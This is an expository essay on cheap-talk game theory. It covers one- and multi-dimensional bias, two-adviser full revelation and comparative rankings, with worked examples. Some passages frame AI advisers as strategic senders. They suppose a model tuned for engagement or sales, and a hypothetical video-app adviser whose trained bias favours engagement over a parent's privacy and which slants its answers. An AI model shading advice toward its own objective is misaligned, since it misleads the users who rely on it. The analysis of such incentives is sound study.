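# Cheap talk when biases differ across several dimensions, and what it implies for AI advisers

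## Cheap talk, and biases that have a direction

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that is free to send, can't be verified and binds nobody. A consultant's opinion is cheap talk, and so is much of what a chatbot tells its user. In the basic situation, an adviser knows the state, which is economists' term for the facts that bear on a decision. A decision-maker who doesn't know the state hears the adviser's message and then acts. The adviser can simply tell the truth if both want the same outcome, but has a reason to shade it if they want different outcomes. The decision-maker knows this, and so has a reason to doubt the message. The theory of cheap talk is about how much information the adviser can still convey despite that doubt.

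A lecturer in a 2025 game theory course on MIT OpenCourseWare explains that an employer who asks job applicants whether they are good workers learns nothing, since everyone says yes, but that a college degree can persuade because some people find it harder to earn than others do. Cheap talk includes neither signals of this kind nor documents that anyone could check. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Truthful AI Advisors* that this makes it the right starting point for language models that give advice. A model writes its answer after it has received the relevant data, and it cannot commit beforehand to a reporting rule that an outsider enforces. Its objective may also differ from the user's, as with a recommender tuned for engagement or a sales assistant tuned for purchases.

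In an equilibrium, each party does the best it can given what the other does. The adviser follows a rule that assigns a message to each state, and no other message would serve it better, given how the decision-maker responds. The decision-maker infers from the message and the adviser's rule what the state is likely to be, and takes the best action given those beliefs. Neither can commit to anything in advance.

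Equilibria can range from babbling to full revelation. In a babbling equilibrium, messages carry no information. Such an equilibrium always exists, because the adviser gains nothing by choosing its messages carefully if the decision-maker ignores them, and the decision-maker is right to ignore uninformative messages. In a fully revealing equilibrium, the decision-maker learns the state exactly, whatever it is.

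### One adviser, one number

*Strategic Information Transmission*, by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), set the pattern for this literature with a game in which the state is a single number. In the textbook version, the state θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The decision-maker chooses an action a and suffers a loss of (a − θ)², so its ideal action is θ. The adviser's loss is (a − θ − b)², so its ideal action is θ + b. Both parties know the adviser's bias, b, but only the adviser knows θ. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, everyone at a central bank may agree that a weaker economy calls for a bigger cut in interest rates, while one adviser always favours a somewhat bigger cut than the others would choose.

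Suppose the adviser reported θ exactly and the decision-maker believed it. With b = 0.12 and a state of 0.5, the adviser would do better to report 0.62, because the decision-maker would then take the action the adviser wants, 0.62. The decision-maker foresees this and subtracts 0.12 from every report. The adviser's best reply is to add 0.24, and the exaggeration keeps growing. No agreed amount of exaggeration is stable, because any rule that lets the decision-maker recover the exact state also lets the adviser pass off its state as a slightly higher one. Full revelation therefore fails for every bias above zero.

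The adviser is worse off too. Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh's slides for *Comparative Cheap Talk* show that its average loss would be b² if it could tell the truth and be believed, but under babbling the loss is b² plus the variance of the state, which here is 1/12.

The adviser can still communicate vaguely. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium it in effect divides the range of states into intervals and reports only which interval contains the true state. The lengths of the intervals follow from the adviser's preferences at each cut-off t between two neighbouring intervals. An adviser that observes exactly t must be indifferent between the two messages. If it strictly preferred one, an adviser that observed a state just on the other side of t would prefer that message too, and t would not be the cut-off. The decision-maker knows only the interval, so it acts at the midpoint.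 The adviser is therefore indifferent only if its ideal action, t + b, lies halfway between the two midpoints.

If the two intervals were equally long, their midpoints would average t, which is too low by b. To raise the average by b while the lower interval stays where it is, the upper midpoint has to rise by 2b. A midpoint moves half as far as the end of its interval, so the far end of the upper interval has to move out by 4b. So each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. An adviser with an upward bias therefore speaks fairly precisely about low states and vaguely about high ones. The vagueness keeps it honest, because saying "high" raises the action more than an adviser who sees a fairly low state would like.

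With b = 0.12, two intervals of lengths ℓ and ℓ + 0.48 fill the range when ℓ = 0.26. The adviser says "low" for states from 0 to 0.26 and "high" for states from 0.26 to 1, and the decision-maker responds with 0.13 or 0.63. When the state is 0.25, the adviser's ideal action is 0.37. That is 0.24 away from the "low" action and 0.26 away from the "high" one, so the adviser prefers to say "low" despite its bias. When the state is 0.27, it prefers to say "high". A third interval does not fit, because the extra lengths of the second and third, 0.48 and 0.96, together exceed the range.

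An interval of length ℓ contributes ℓ³/12 to the decision-maker's average squared error, so the total error with this advice is (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035. Without advice it is 1/12, or about 0.083, so even a one-word report from an adviser known to be biased removes more than half of the error.

In general, an equilibrium can have N intervals only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. Two intervals need a bias below 1/4, three below 1/12, and four below 1/24. At b = 0.25 the lower of two intervals would have zero length, so babbling is the only equilibrium at that bias or above. Hasani Balyani and colleagues worked out the most informative equilibrium for several smaller biases, and the last row adds b = 0.25.

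| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | full revelation | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (babbling) | 0.0833 |

These are best cases. Coarser equilibria exist alongside each of them, down to babbling, and the parties need not end up in the finest one. Crawford and Sobel give a reason to expect that they will. Under some further assumptions, both parties prefer the finest equilibrium if asked before the adviser learns the state. The adviser prefers it because no reporting rule can raise the average action. The decision-maker always acts on a correct expectation, so its actions average out to the average state whatever rule the adviser uses. The adviser can only reduce the noise, and finer intervals do that.

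Crawford and Sobel also showed, under the same assumptions, that the decision-maker does better in this equilibrium the closer the two parties' preferences are. Political scientists turned the idea into a rule of thumb about legislatures, which Keith Krehbiel called the outlier principle: the more extreme a specialist committee's preferences, the less the rest of the chamber can learn from it.

### When the bias is a vector

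Few decisions involve only one dimension. A working-paper version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini 1999) opens with the 1977 debate over the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. The House had to weigh the bill's benefits for health and the environment against the loss of jobs. The environmental lobby and the car industry both knew far more than the House did, and both had strong biases. By the outlier principle, the House should have given little weight to either. Yet the debate brought out a good deal of information. The environmentalists presented evidence on health, their opponents presented evidence on unemployment, and each side largely ignored the other's subject. Battaglini's explanation is that what matters is the direction in which an adviser would move the decision from the decision-maker's ideal, not the distance between what the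 two want.

With several dimensions, the state θ and the action are both points, with one coordinate for each dimension. The bias becomes a vector b from the decision-maker's ideal action to the adviser's, so it has both a size (its length) and a direction. On a line the only directions are up and down, which is why the one-dimensional theory can treat bias as little more than an amount.

Suppose an adviser and a decision-maker are choosing a meeting place on a map. Only the adviser knows the best spot for the decision-maker, and the adviser would rather meet five kilometres east of it. They agree on how far north to go, and they would still agree if this bias were five hundred kilometres. If the bias pointed north-east instead, they would agree on how far to go along a line running from north-west to south-east. A direction of agreement is a direction of change in the action along which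 the adviser and decision-maker want the same point. With equal weights on all dimensions, it is any direction at right angles to the bias vector.

Pythagoras's theorem gives the reason. Describe every point by two new coordinates, u across the arrow and v along it, and write B for the arrow's length. The losses are then:

- decision-maker: (a_u − θ_u)² + (a_v − θ_v)²
- adviser: (a_u − θ_u)² + (a_v − θ_v − B)²

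The terms in u are identical for both players, so they disagree only about v, where the disagreement has the same form as in the one-dimensional game with a bias of B. There is only one direction of conflict however many dimensions there are, so three dimensions leave two independent directions of agreement at right angles to it, and ten leave nine.

In *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin illustrate the same fact differently. They restrict actions to a line perpendicular to the bias vector. The adviser picks the point on that line nearest its own ideal. Because the bias shifts this ideal away from the true state at right angles to the line, the same point is also nearest the true state, and the decision-maker would have picked it too. The choice is the same however large the bias is.

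An AI adviser can be misaligned in this way. Suppose a parent asks one how to set up a video app for a child. The app has three settings, each on a scale from 0 to 1: how hard it works to hold attention (engagement), how tightly it protects personal data (privacy), and how strictly it filters doubtful claims (accuracy). The best settings for the parent depend on facts that only the adviser has. Suppose they are (0.5, 0.7, 0.6), and that training has left the adviser with a bias vector of (0.3, −0.4, 0). The adviser then favors more engagement and less privacy than is best for the parent, with no bias on accuracy, so its own ideal is (0.8, 0.3, 0.6).

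The parent can learn very little from the size of this bias, 0.5, alone. The parent and the adviser want the same accuracy setting. They also agree on a weighted sum of the other two settings, 0.8 times engagement plus 0.6 times privacy. This sum is 0.82 at both of their ideals, because the adviser's higher engagement setting raises it by exactly as much as the lower privacy setting reduces it. They disagree only along the remaining direction, in which engagement increases at the expense of privacy.

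The parent needs the whole list of numbers to find that mixture. A parent who got the size right but thought the vector was (0.4, −0.3, 0) would ask about 0.6 times engagement plus 0.8 times privacy, and the two ideals are 0.14 apart on that quantity. The adviser would then have a reason to slant its answer to a question the parent thought was safe.

The right angle between the line of agreement and the bias also depends on the adviser giving equal weight to errors on each dimension, so the decision-maker has to know the adviser's weights as well as the direction of its bias. For weights α₁ and α₂ in two dimensions, Levy and Razin give the slope of the line as −(α₁b₁)/(α₂b₂). In the example, privacy rises along the line by 0.75 for each unit of engagement if the weights are equal, and by 1.5 if the adviser gives engagement twice the weight of privacy.

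Some advisers have state-independent preferences, meaning that how much they like each action doesn't depend on the facts. In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) mention salespeople who want to sell whatever carries the higher commission, politicians who want to win and lawyers who want a favourable ruling. If there is only one dimension and the adviser always wants a higher action, the adviser can convey nothing, because if two messages led to different actions, it would always send the one that led to the higher action.

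With two dimensions, an adviser can be indifferent between different combinations of beliefs. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, describes a news network that profits when its audience takes two political scandals seriously, and profits four times as much from the first as from the second. If the audience rates the first scandal one notch lower and the second four notches higher, the network's profit doesn't change, so it gains nothing by misleading the audience about trade-offs at that rate. Its rates of profit, 4 and 1, play the same role as the bias vector. An adviser whose ideal point is very far away has nearly the same incentives as one with state-independent preferences, because the circles that join equally good actions for that adviser are almost straight near the actions the decision-maker would consider.

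### Five views on how much gets through

An adviser and a decision-maker who agree about one dimension of the action may still fail to communicate about it. A message about that dimension may also change what the decision-maker believes about the dimension they disagree on, and the adviser cares about that. Much of the disagreement among theorists is about when this happens and whether the decision-maker can prevent it.

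Battaglini (2002) has the most hopeful result. In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, he argues that with more than one adviser and more than one dimension, full revelation is possible in all but exceptional cases, however large the conflict, if the decision-maker relies on each adviser only where that adviser's interests agree with the decision-maker's own. In *Comparative cheap talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007) argue that a single adviser with a strong bias on every issue can still credibly rank the issues against each other without saying how high any of them is.

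Levy and Razin (2007), in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, are more pessimistic about a single adviser. Information on one dimension often reveals something about others, and in their analysis a large enough conflict of interest then prevents the adviser from communicating anything informative, except in knife-edge cases. Game theorists who reexamined Battaglini's result argue that it depends on two strong assumptions, that the decision-maker can take any action and that it knows each adviser's bias, and that the conflict matters again if either fails. Most recently, computer scientists who study AI alignment have argued that a user can do well by consulting several misaligned AI systems that compete for influence, as long as some weighted average of the systems' utility functions is close to the user's own.

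## The view that two advisers can be made to reveal everything

A decision-maker who can't fully trust one adviser can ask another who knows the same facts. Battaglini argues that this is almost always enough to get the advisers to reveal everything they know if the decision has at least two dimensions. A second adviser helps less reliably in one dimension, because both advisers report on the same quantity and the outcome depends on what the decision-maker believes when their reports differ.

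### Two advisers and one number

Suppose both advisers want a higher action than the decision-maker does. The decision-maker privately asks each adviser for the state and acts on the lower answer. If one adviser tells the truth, the other can't raise the action by exaggerating, because the decision-maker ignores the higher answer. The other adviser could lower the action by understating, but doesn't want to. So telling the truth is an equilibrium, but a fragile one. Battaglini points out that if the advisers meet beforehand, they can agree to exaggerate by the same modest amount, and neither has a reason to break the agreement.

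The rule also stops working if the advisers speak in turn. The first adviser can exaggerate a little and count on the second, who also wants a higher action, to go along. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan 1999) proved that no equilibrium is fully revealing when two advisers speak in turn about a single number. If both biases point the same way, the decision-maker does no better with two advisers than with the less biased one alone. If the biases point opposite ways, the second adviser helps unless both are extremists. The published version of *A Model of Expertise* (2001) adds that opposed advisers may reveal everything in a longer debate that allows rebuttals.

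In a 1989 model by Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel, two expert committee members with opposed biases report to a legislature at the same time. One member wants an action b above the legislature's ideal, the other wants one b below it, and the state is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. In *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017) explain that in the equilibrium, the legislature believes the reports if they agree, but if they conflict, it concludes that neither contains any information and chooses the action 1/2.

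Let b be 0.1. When the state is 0.25, the adviser with the upward bias would like an action of 0.35. Telling the truth leads to 0.25, which is 0.1 away from that ideal, while a conflicting report would lead to 0.5, which is 0.15 away, so it tells the truth. When the state is 0.35, it would like 0.45, and 0.5 is closer to that than 0.35 is, so it would rather contradict its colleague. The other adviser's incentives are the mirror image. The legislature therefore learns the exact state below 0.3 and above 0.7, but between those values it learns only that the state is in that range. In general the range is 4b long, and the average squared error is (4b)³/12, or 16b³/3. With b = 0.1 that is about 0.005, against 0.031 for the best equilibrium with a single adviser of the same bias.

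In *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (2001), Krishna and Morgan showed that the same legislature can do better still, with an equilibrium that is fully revealing for every b up to 1/4. This fits a general condition that Battaglini had proved for opposed advisers who report simultaneously. Full revelation is possible if and only if the sizes of the two biases add up to no more than half the length of the range of states.

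The improvement comes entirely from what the legislature does when the advisers contradict each other. It can't tell which adviser lied, so it needs an action that would hurt either of them. Suppose b is 0.1 again, the upward-biased adviser reports 0.6 and the downward-biased one reports 0.5. Under an example rule from Battaglini, the legislature then chooses 0. If the true state is 0.5, the upward-biased adviser lied in the hope of getting 0.6. If the true state is 0.6, the downward-biased adviser lied in the hope of getting 0.5. In both cases, 0 is a terrible result for the adviser that lied.

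But a decision-maker in a cheap talk game can't commit to a punishment. It will act at 0 only if it thinks 0 is the best action. So if one adviser reports 0.5 and the other 0.6, it has to conclude that the state is 0. The definition of equilibrium allows this because the advisers never contradict each other if both follow their rules, and the decision-maker may believe anything after an event that never occurs. It is hard to imagine a real legislature reasoning this way.

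Battaglini therefore adds a small chance of observational error. With probability ε, each adviser observes a random state instead of the true one, and it can't tell when this has happened. An equilibrium passes the test if it survives whenever ε is small enough. Honest advisers now sometimes contradict each other, so the decision-maker has to interpret contradictions. In the simplest case, where mistaken observations have the same distribution as true states, one of the two reports is probably right but the decision-maker can't tell which, so its best guess is close to their midpoint. An adviser with an upward bias of 0.1 can then exaggerate by 0.2 and get almost exactly the action it wants.

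Truthful reporting fails this test in one dimension for every range of states and every pair of biases. Advisers might use a code instead. For example, each could name a set of states, with only the true state in both sets. Battaglini proved that if both biases are large enough, no such code passes the test either.

### Asking each adviser a different question

With two dimensions, the decision-maker can avoid contradictory answers by asking each adviser a different question. Suppose the decision-maker is choosing a place on a map to meet two advisers. One adviser wants to meet further east than is best for the decision-maker, and the other wants to meet further north. The decision-maker asks the adviser with the eastward bias how far north to go, and asks the other how far east. Each adviser wants the decision-maker to get the coordinate it reports exactly right, and cannot influence the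 coordinate on which it is biased. Lai, Lim and Wang later tested a simple game of this kind in the laboratory, in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2015).

Few pairs of biases line up with the dimensions of a decision or are perpendicular to each other. Battaglini handles the other pairs by choosing new axes, so that each adviser's report can move the action only in a direction perpendicular to that adviser's own bias vector. For example, suppose two advisers have biases (2, 1) and (1, −1), and the state is (4, 1).

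| | Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias vector | (2, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Ideal action | (6, 2) | (5, 0) |
| Direction in which its report moves the action | (1, −2) | (1, 1) |
| Truthful report | 1 | 3 |
| Squared distance from its ideal if it misreports by t | 5t² + 5 | 2t² + 2 |

Each adviser reports one number. The decision-maker multiplies adviser 1's number by (1, −2) and adviser 2's by (1, 1), then takes the sum as its action. Every point in the plane can be written as such a sum in exactly one way. For example, the state (4, 1) is 1 times (1, −2) plus 3 times (1, 1), so the truthful reports are 1 and 3.

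Suppose adviser 2 reports 3, as it should, but adviser 1 reports 1 + t. The action is then (4 + t, 1 − 2t), and its squared distance from adviser 1's ideal is

(t − 2)² + (−2t − 1)² = 5t² + 5.

The terms −4t and +4t cancel, because (1, −2) is at right angles to (2, 1). The remaining expression is smallest when t is zero. The action is still some distance from adviser 1's ideal, but no other report would bring it closer, so adviser 1 tells the truth. The same calculation for adviser 2 gives 2t² + 2.

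If adviser 1's bias is a hundred times larger, (200, 100), the squared distance becomes 5t² + 50,000. The adviser is far more dissatisfied with the outcome, but its best report is still 1 because only the constant has changed. This is why the size of the conflict doesn't matter in Battaglini's result.

The decision-maker has no reason to depart from its side of the arrangement either, because the two reports give it the exact state, which is also its ideal action. It doesn't need to make any threats.

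### What each adviser reports

Adviser 1's report of 1 is a coordinate in this particular pair of directions, which differs from the state's projection on (1, −2). That projection is the point closest to the state on the line along (1, −2), and it equals 0.4 times (1, −2). The projection on adviser 2's direction is 2.5 times (1, 1). Adding the two projections gives (2.9, 1.7), which is the wrong action. Coordinates and projections are the same only if the two directions are at right angles.

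The decision-maker could recover the state from the two projections by solving a pair of equations, but adviser 1 would then have a reason to lie. With adviser 2's projection fixed, changing adviser 1's report would move the action along (1, −1), which is not perpendicular to adviser 1's bias. By reporting 0.7 instead of 0.4, adviser 1 could shift the action to (4.5, 0.5) and reduce the squared distance between the action and adviser 1's ideal from 5 to 4.5.

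Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, suggest picturing the construction as a coordinate system with tilted axes, in which each adviser reports one coordinate. In the example, adviser 1 reports how far the state lies along adviser 2's bias. Adviser 2's own report always contributes a multiple of (1, 1), which is at right angles to that bias, so adviser 2 has no influence in the direction it most wants to push. Likewise, adviser 2 reports how far the state lies along adviser 1's bias.

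Battaglini notes that each adviser could just as well describe the whole state instead of reporting a single coordinate, provided that the decision-maker uses only that coordinate and ignores the rest.

The equilibrium is also robust to observational error. Any two numbers describe a possible state, so the reports can't contradict each other, and deterring lies doesn't require the decision-maker to hold implausible beliefs. A small chance that one adviser is mistaken hardly changes how the decision-maker should interpret the reports. But the decision-maker has only one source for each coordinate, so it can't detect an honest mistake by comparing the two advisers.

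### More dimensions, and parallel biases

Two advisers are enough to reveal everything in any number of dimensions, because each conflicts with the decision-maker in only one direction. One adviser can therefore report every coordinate but one. The other can supply the remaining coordinate as long as it conflicts with the decision-maker in a different direction.

For instance, the parent with the video app had an adviser that favoured more engagement and less privacy but had no bias on accuracy. If a second adviser is biased only on accuracy, the parent can ask the first about accuracy and the second about engagement and privacy.

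The construction fails if the two bias vectors are parallel, whether they point in the same or opposite directions. If the biases are (2, 1) and (−4, −2), both advisers agree with the decision-maker only along (1, −2), so they can reveal where the state lies in that direction. Learning its position along the line of conflict is still the one-dimensional problem. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that two advisers whose biases point in exactly the same direction can always reveal everything, but the decision-maker then has to follow a version of the rule of believing the lower report, which has the same weaknesses as in one dimension.

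Two biases would be exactly parallel only by coincidence, and Battaglini's proof works for any other angle between them. A very small angle would make the arrangement useless in practice, though. Suppose the biases are (2, 1) and (2, 1.01). The directions of agreement are then (1, −2) and (1.01, −2), and to describe the state (4, 1) the advisers have to report −450.5 and 450. The two contributions almost cancel out, so an error of one per cent in either number would move the action by about ten units, more than twice the state's distance from the origin. Advisers are therefore more useful when their biases differ a lot in direction than when they differ only slightly.

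### Unequal weights

So far each adviser has cared equally about errors on both dimensions. Suppose instead that adviser 1, whose bias is still (2, 1), gives errors on the second dimension four times the weight of errors on the first. If its report moved the action by t along (1, −2), as before, its loss would be

(t − 2)² + 4(−2t − 1)² = 17t² + 12t + 8.

This loss is smallest when t is about −0.35, so the adviser would now distort its report. The direction of agreement is now (2, −1). Along it, the loss is 8t² + 8, which is smallest at t = 0, so the adviser again does best by reporting truthfully.

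The decision-maker can find this direction using the gradient of the adviser's utility, which points where utility rises fastest. At the decision-maker's ideal point, the gradient is proportional to the bias vector with each entry multiplied by its weight. Here that is (2, 4), and (2, −1) is at right angles to it. With equal weights, the gradient and the bias vector point the same way, so the bias vector alone was enough before.

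The change also affects adviser 2's report. The state (4, 1) is 1 times (2, −1) plus 2 times (1, 1), so adviser 2 should now report 2 instead of 3, although neither its preferences nor the facts have changed.

The argument doesn't depend on squared losses. An indifference curve joins actions that an adviser likes equally, and the line that touches this curve at the decision-maker's ideal point is at right angles to the gradient of the adviser's utility there. If that utility is strictly concave, meaning roughly that each further step towards the adviser's ideal is worth less than the last, it falls in both directions from that point along the line. An adviser who can move the action only along this line will therefore leave it at the decision-maker's ideal point. Battaglini's general condition for two dimensions is that the two advisers' gradients at that point are not parallel, regardless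 of how far away either adviser's ideal is.

### Committees and lobbies

Battaglini used this result to challenge the outlier principle, the rule of thumb that extreme committees are less informative. Evidence from the US Congress had seemed to count against the view that committees exist to inform the chamber, because some committees seemed too far from the rest of the chamber to be trusted. Krehbiel found no significant ideological bias in many committees, but about a third did show significant bias, including Armed Services, Foreign Affairs, and Education and Labor. In 1994, Londregan and Snyder judged their results inconsistent with models that emphasise committees' expertise.

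In Battaglini's model, two committees can both have preferences far from the chamber's and still reveal everything between them, provided that their biases point in different directions. He suggests that researchers look for pairs of experts who conflict with each other on different dimensions, instead of measuring how far each one is from the median legislator. In his view, the result shows that extreme committees don't disprove the informational theory, but it doesn't refute the rival view that committees exist to distribute benefits. In one dimension, the outlier principle may well be right. Battaglini and colleagues later found in a one-dimensional laboratory experiment that decision-makers did worse when their advisers' biases were larger.

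The model also suggests that a committee doesn't necessarily dominate a chamber that accepts every proposal it makes within its jurisdiction. The chamber may have drawn the jurisdiction so that the proposal the committee likes best is also the chamber's favourite, in which case the chamber loses nothing by letting the committee choose.

The debate on the Clean Air Act, an example Battaglini took from earlier work by David Austen-Smith, is a less convincing illustration. The two lobbies did divide the subject between them, as the advisers in the model do. But if the environmentalists wanted cleaner air than the House did, and the car industry wanted to protect more jobs, then under the model the House should have relied on the environmentalists for the effect on jobs, where they had no reason to mislead it, and on the car industry for the effect on health. In the actual debate, each side instead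 talked about the consequences that helped its own case. The lobbies were also choosing which data to disclose, and disclosing data that others can check is not cheap talk.

### Collusion and speaking in turn

In the worked example, both advisers would be better off if they lied together. At the state (4, 1), reports of 1.5 and 4 would produce the action (5.5, 1), which is closer to both of their ideals than (4, 1) is. The decision-maker is protected because neither adviser would keep to the deal. If adviser 2 reports 4, adviser 1 does best by reporting 1.2 instead of the agreed 1.5. Adviser 2 then does best by reporting 3.1. Each further adjustment brings the reports closer to 1 and 3, the only pair from which neither adviser wants to move. Battaglini proved that this holds for every pair of non-parallel biases when losses are quadratic, and noted that it can fail for other utility functions.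 His result covers private understandings between the advisers, but not contracts they can enforce or two advisers controlled by one owner.

The order in which the advisers speak matters more. Suppose adviser 2 hears adviser 1's report before giving its own. If adviser 1 says 4/3 instead of 1, adviser 2's best reply is 3 1/6 instead of 3, and the action becomes (4.5, 0.5). The squared distance between the action and adviser 1's ideal falls from 5 to 4.5, and the squared distance for adviser 2 falls from 2 to 0.5. Both advisers gain without any agreement between them, and the decision-maker no longer learns the truth.

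By speaking first, adviser 1 can in effect move the action along adviser 2's bias vector, because adviser 2 will always return the result to the point on that line that adviser 1 has made available. Adviser 1 gains nothing from this if the line is at right angles to its own bias. Battaglini's version for advisers who speak in turn therefore requires their gradients to be at right angles, as they would be with biases of (2, 1) and (1, −2). If the decision-maker can keep the advisers from hearing each other, the biases only have to be non-parallel. Battaglini thinks that advisers usually don't hear each other, since policy makers don't generally pass on what their experts have told them.

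### What the construction assumes

Battaglini doesn't expect literal full revelation in real life. He presents the result as an account of how information gets from biased experts to a decision-maker, under much the same assumptions that earlier authors had made in one dimension. Some of those assumptions have more work to do here:

- Both advisers know the state exactly. Since each coordinate has a single source, any error in a report goes straight into the action.
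- All three parties know the direction of each adviser's gradient at the decision-maker's ideal point, and that direction is the same in every state. An adviser doesn't have to know how far away the other's ideal is. But if the decision-maker has a direction wrong, it lets an adviser move the action along a line on which lying pays, as in the example with unequal weights.
- The decision-maker can take any action at all. If it can't, two reports may combine into an action outside the feasible set, and as Ambrus and Takahashi point out, the decision-maker then has to decide what to believe about an impossible pair of reports, just as it did in one dimension.
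- The advisers report without hearing each other and can't enforce a joint lie.

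## The view that one biased adviser can still make credible comparisons

Battaglini's construction needs a second adviser, but often there is only one. Chakraborty and Harbaugh instead have a single adviser compare issues with each other. A comparison raises the decision-maker's opinion of one issue and lowers its opinion of another, so the adviser can't use it to oversell everything at once.

### Ranking two issues

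In *Comparative cheap talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh describe a professor who recommends students to an employer and wants the employer to overrate every student. Suppose two students' abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The employer wants to estimate each ability correctly, but the professor wants each estimate to be too high by b. If b is 1/4 or more, the professor can't say anything credible about one student in isolation, as in the one-dimensional game.

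Now let the professor say only which student is better. The higher of two such numbers is 2/3 on average and the lower is 1/3, so an employer who believes the ranking will estimate 2/3 for the better student and 1/3 for the other. If student 1 is better, the professor can bring about the estimates (2/3, 1/3) by telling the truth or (1/3, 2/3) by lying. Subtracting one sum of squared losses from the other gives

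loss from lying − loss from telling the truth = (2/3)(θ₁ − θ₂).

The bias b cancels out, and the right-hand side is positive whenever student 1 is better. For example, suppose the abilities are 0.8 and 0.5. With no bias, the professor's loss is 0.046 from telling the truth and 0.246 from lying. With a bias of 2, the losses are 9.246 and 9.446. Both are much larger, but lying still adds 0.2 to the loss.

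When the biases are equal, the bias vector is (b, b) and the direction of agreement is (1, −1). Swapping the two estimates moves the action along that direction, so the professor and the employer agree on which estimate should be higher.

The result does not require squared losses. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's general condition is a complementarity between the facts and the action, meaning that for any two actions on an issue, the gain from taking the higher one over the lower must not shrink as θ rises. A truthful ranking is an equilibrium if both parties' preferences satisfy this condition, add up across issues and are the same for every issue, and if the decision-maker has no prior reason to expect θ to be higher on one issue than on another.

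The proof shows that a series of swaps can turn any false ranking into the true one without making the adviser worse off at any step. The decision-maker's complementarity ensures that it takes higher actions on issues ranked higher. If the adviser has ranked a weaker issue above a stronger one, swapping them moves the higher action to the stronger issue, where it is worth at least as much to the adviser.

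A professor who hoped to keep the best student as a research assistant might violate the condition. If that professor gained more from an employer hiring a weak student than a strong one, the employer could no longer trust the ranking. Wanting every student to get a job, regardless of ability, would not make the ranking less trustworthy.

### How much a ranking conveys

With N independent issues of this kind, the decision-maker's estimate for the issue in position j, counting from the bottom, is j/(N + 1). The average squared error per issue is then 1/(6(N + 1)). With one issue there is nothing to rank, and the error is 1/12, the same as under babbling. With two issues it is 1/18, a third less. As N grows the error goes to zero, because the decision-maker can infer an issue's value almost exactly from its position in a long list. Similarly, an employer who learns that a student ranked 300th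 out of 1,000 knows roughly how able the student is, provided the employer knows how ability is distributed.

This depends on the values being independent of one another. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's example, a stock analyst's clients know that each stock's value is the sum of a market-wide factor and a company-specific factor. A complete ranking of many stocks reveals the company-specific factors but not whether the whole market is overvalued.

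A decision-maker could also let the adviser decide. If the adviser can choose any action, it chooses θ + b on every issue, which gives the decision-maker a loss of b² per issue. With only one issue, delegating is often better than asking for advice. When b = 0.12, for example, the loss is 0.014 under delegation and 0.035 in the best equilibrium with advice. But as the number of issues grows, the loss per issue from delegation stays the same, while the loss per issue from relying on the adviser's ranking falls.

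| Issues ranked | Average squared error per issue | Bias above which ranking beats delegation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.04 |

When the adviser's bias is small, having it report on each issue separately, in intervals, is also better than having it rank two issues. The ranking becomes better than separate reports at a bias of about 0.19, and above 0.24 it is better than delegation too. If the adviser's bias is extreme and the highest action it can take is 1, it will choose 1 on every issue under delegation. The resulting error of 1/3 is four times the error from ignoring the adviser completely.

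A decision-maker who can make binding promises, which cheap talk doesn't require, can instead let the adviser choose from a limited menu of actions. Chakraborty and Harbaugh point out that this always does at least as well as cheap talk, because the menu can consist of the actions the decision-maker would have taken after each message.

The adviser may prefer a vaguer ranking. Suppose the employer hires any student with an expected ability above 0.6, and the professor has three students. A complete ranking leads the employer to estimate their abilities at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, so only one student gets a job. If the professor names the best two without saying which is better, the employer's estimate for each is 5/8, and it hires both. With a very large class, the professor can put 80 per cent of the students in the top category and get them all hired, while a complete ranking would get jobs for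 only 40 per cent. Chakraborty and Harbaugh suggest that this may be why some elite universities inflate grades or withhold them from employers. The partial ranking is truthful and credible, but it suits the professor better than the employer.

### When the biases differ

So far the professor has had the same bias for both students. Suppose instead that the bias is 0.2 larger for student 1 than for student 2, and that the employer takes the ranking at face value. The professor will then name student 1 whenever θ₁ + 0.2 is greater than θ₂. The ranking is wrong if student 2 is better by less than 0.2, which happens 18 per cent of the time.

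An employer who knows about the favouritism can allow for it. Because the two estimates always add up to 1 in this example, the only thing left to settle is student 1's lead, θ₁ − θ₂. The professor wants the employer to overestimate that lead by 0.2. This is a one-dimensional game with a bias of 0.2, and it has a solution of the usual kind, in which the professor names student 2 only if that student is ahead by more than a fixed handicap. Chakraborty and Harbaugh derive an equation for the handicap h:

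h(h² − 3h − 1) / (3(h² − 2h − 1)) = b₁ − b₂.

For a gap of 0.2, h is about 0.47. The professor names student 2 in only 14 per cent of cases, and the employer then estimates 0.18 for student 1 and 0.82 for student 2. When the professor names student 1, the estimates are 0.55 and 0.45. The employer is therefore sceptical of praise for student 1, the professor's favourite, and gives much more weight to praise for student 2.

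This is stable because a professor who sees student 2 ahead by exactly 0.47 is indifferent between the two messages. The employer expects student 1's lead to be about 0.11 after one message and −0.65 after the other, and this professor wants the employer to believe it is −0.27, which is midway between them. The advice removes about a fifth of the employer's error, compared with a third when the biases are equal. Only the gap between the biases matters here, so a professor with biases of 10.2 and 10 is as informative as one with biases of 0.2 and 0.

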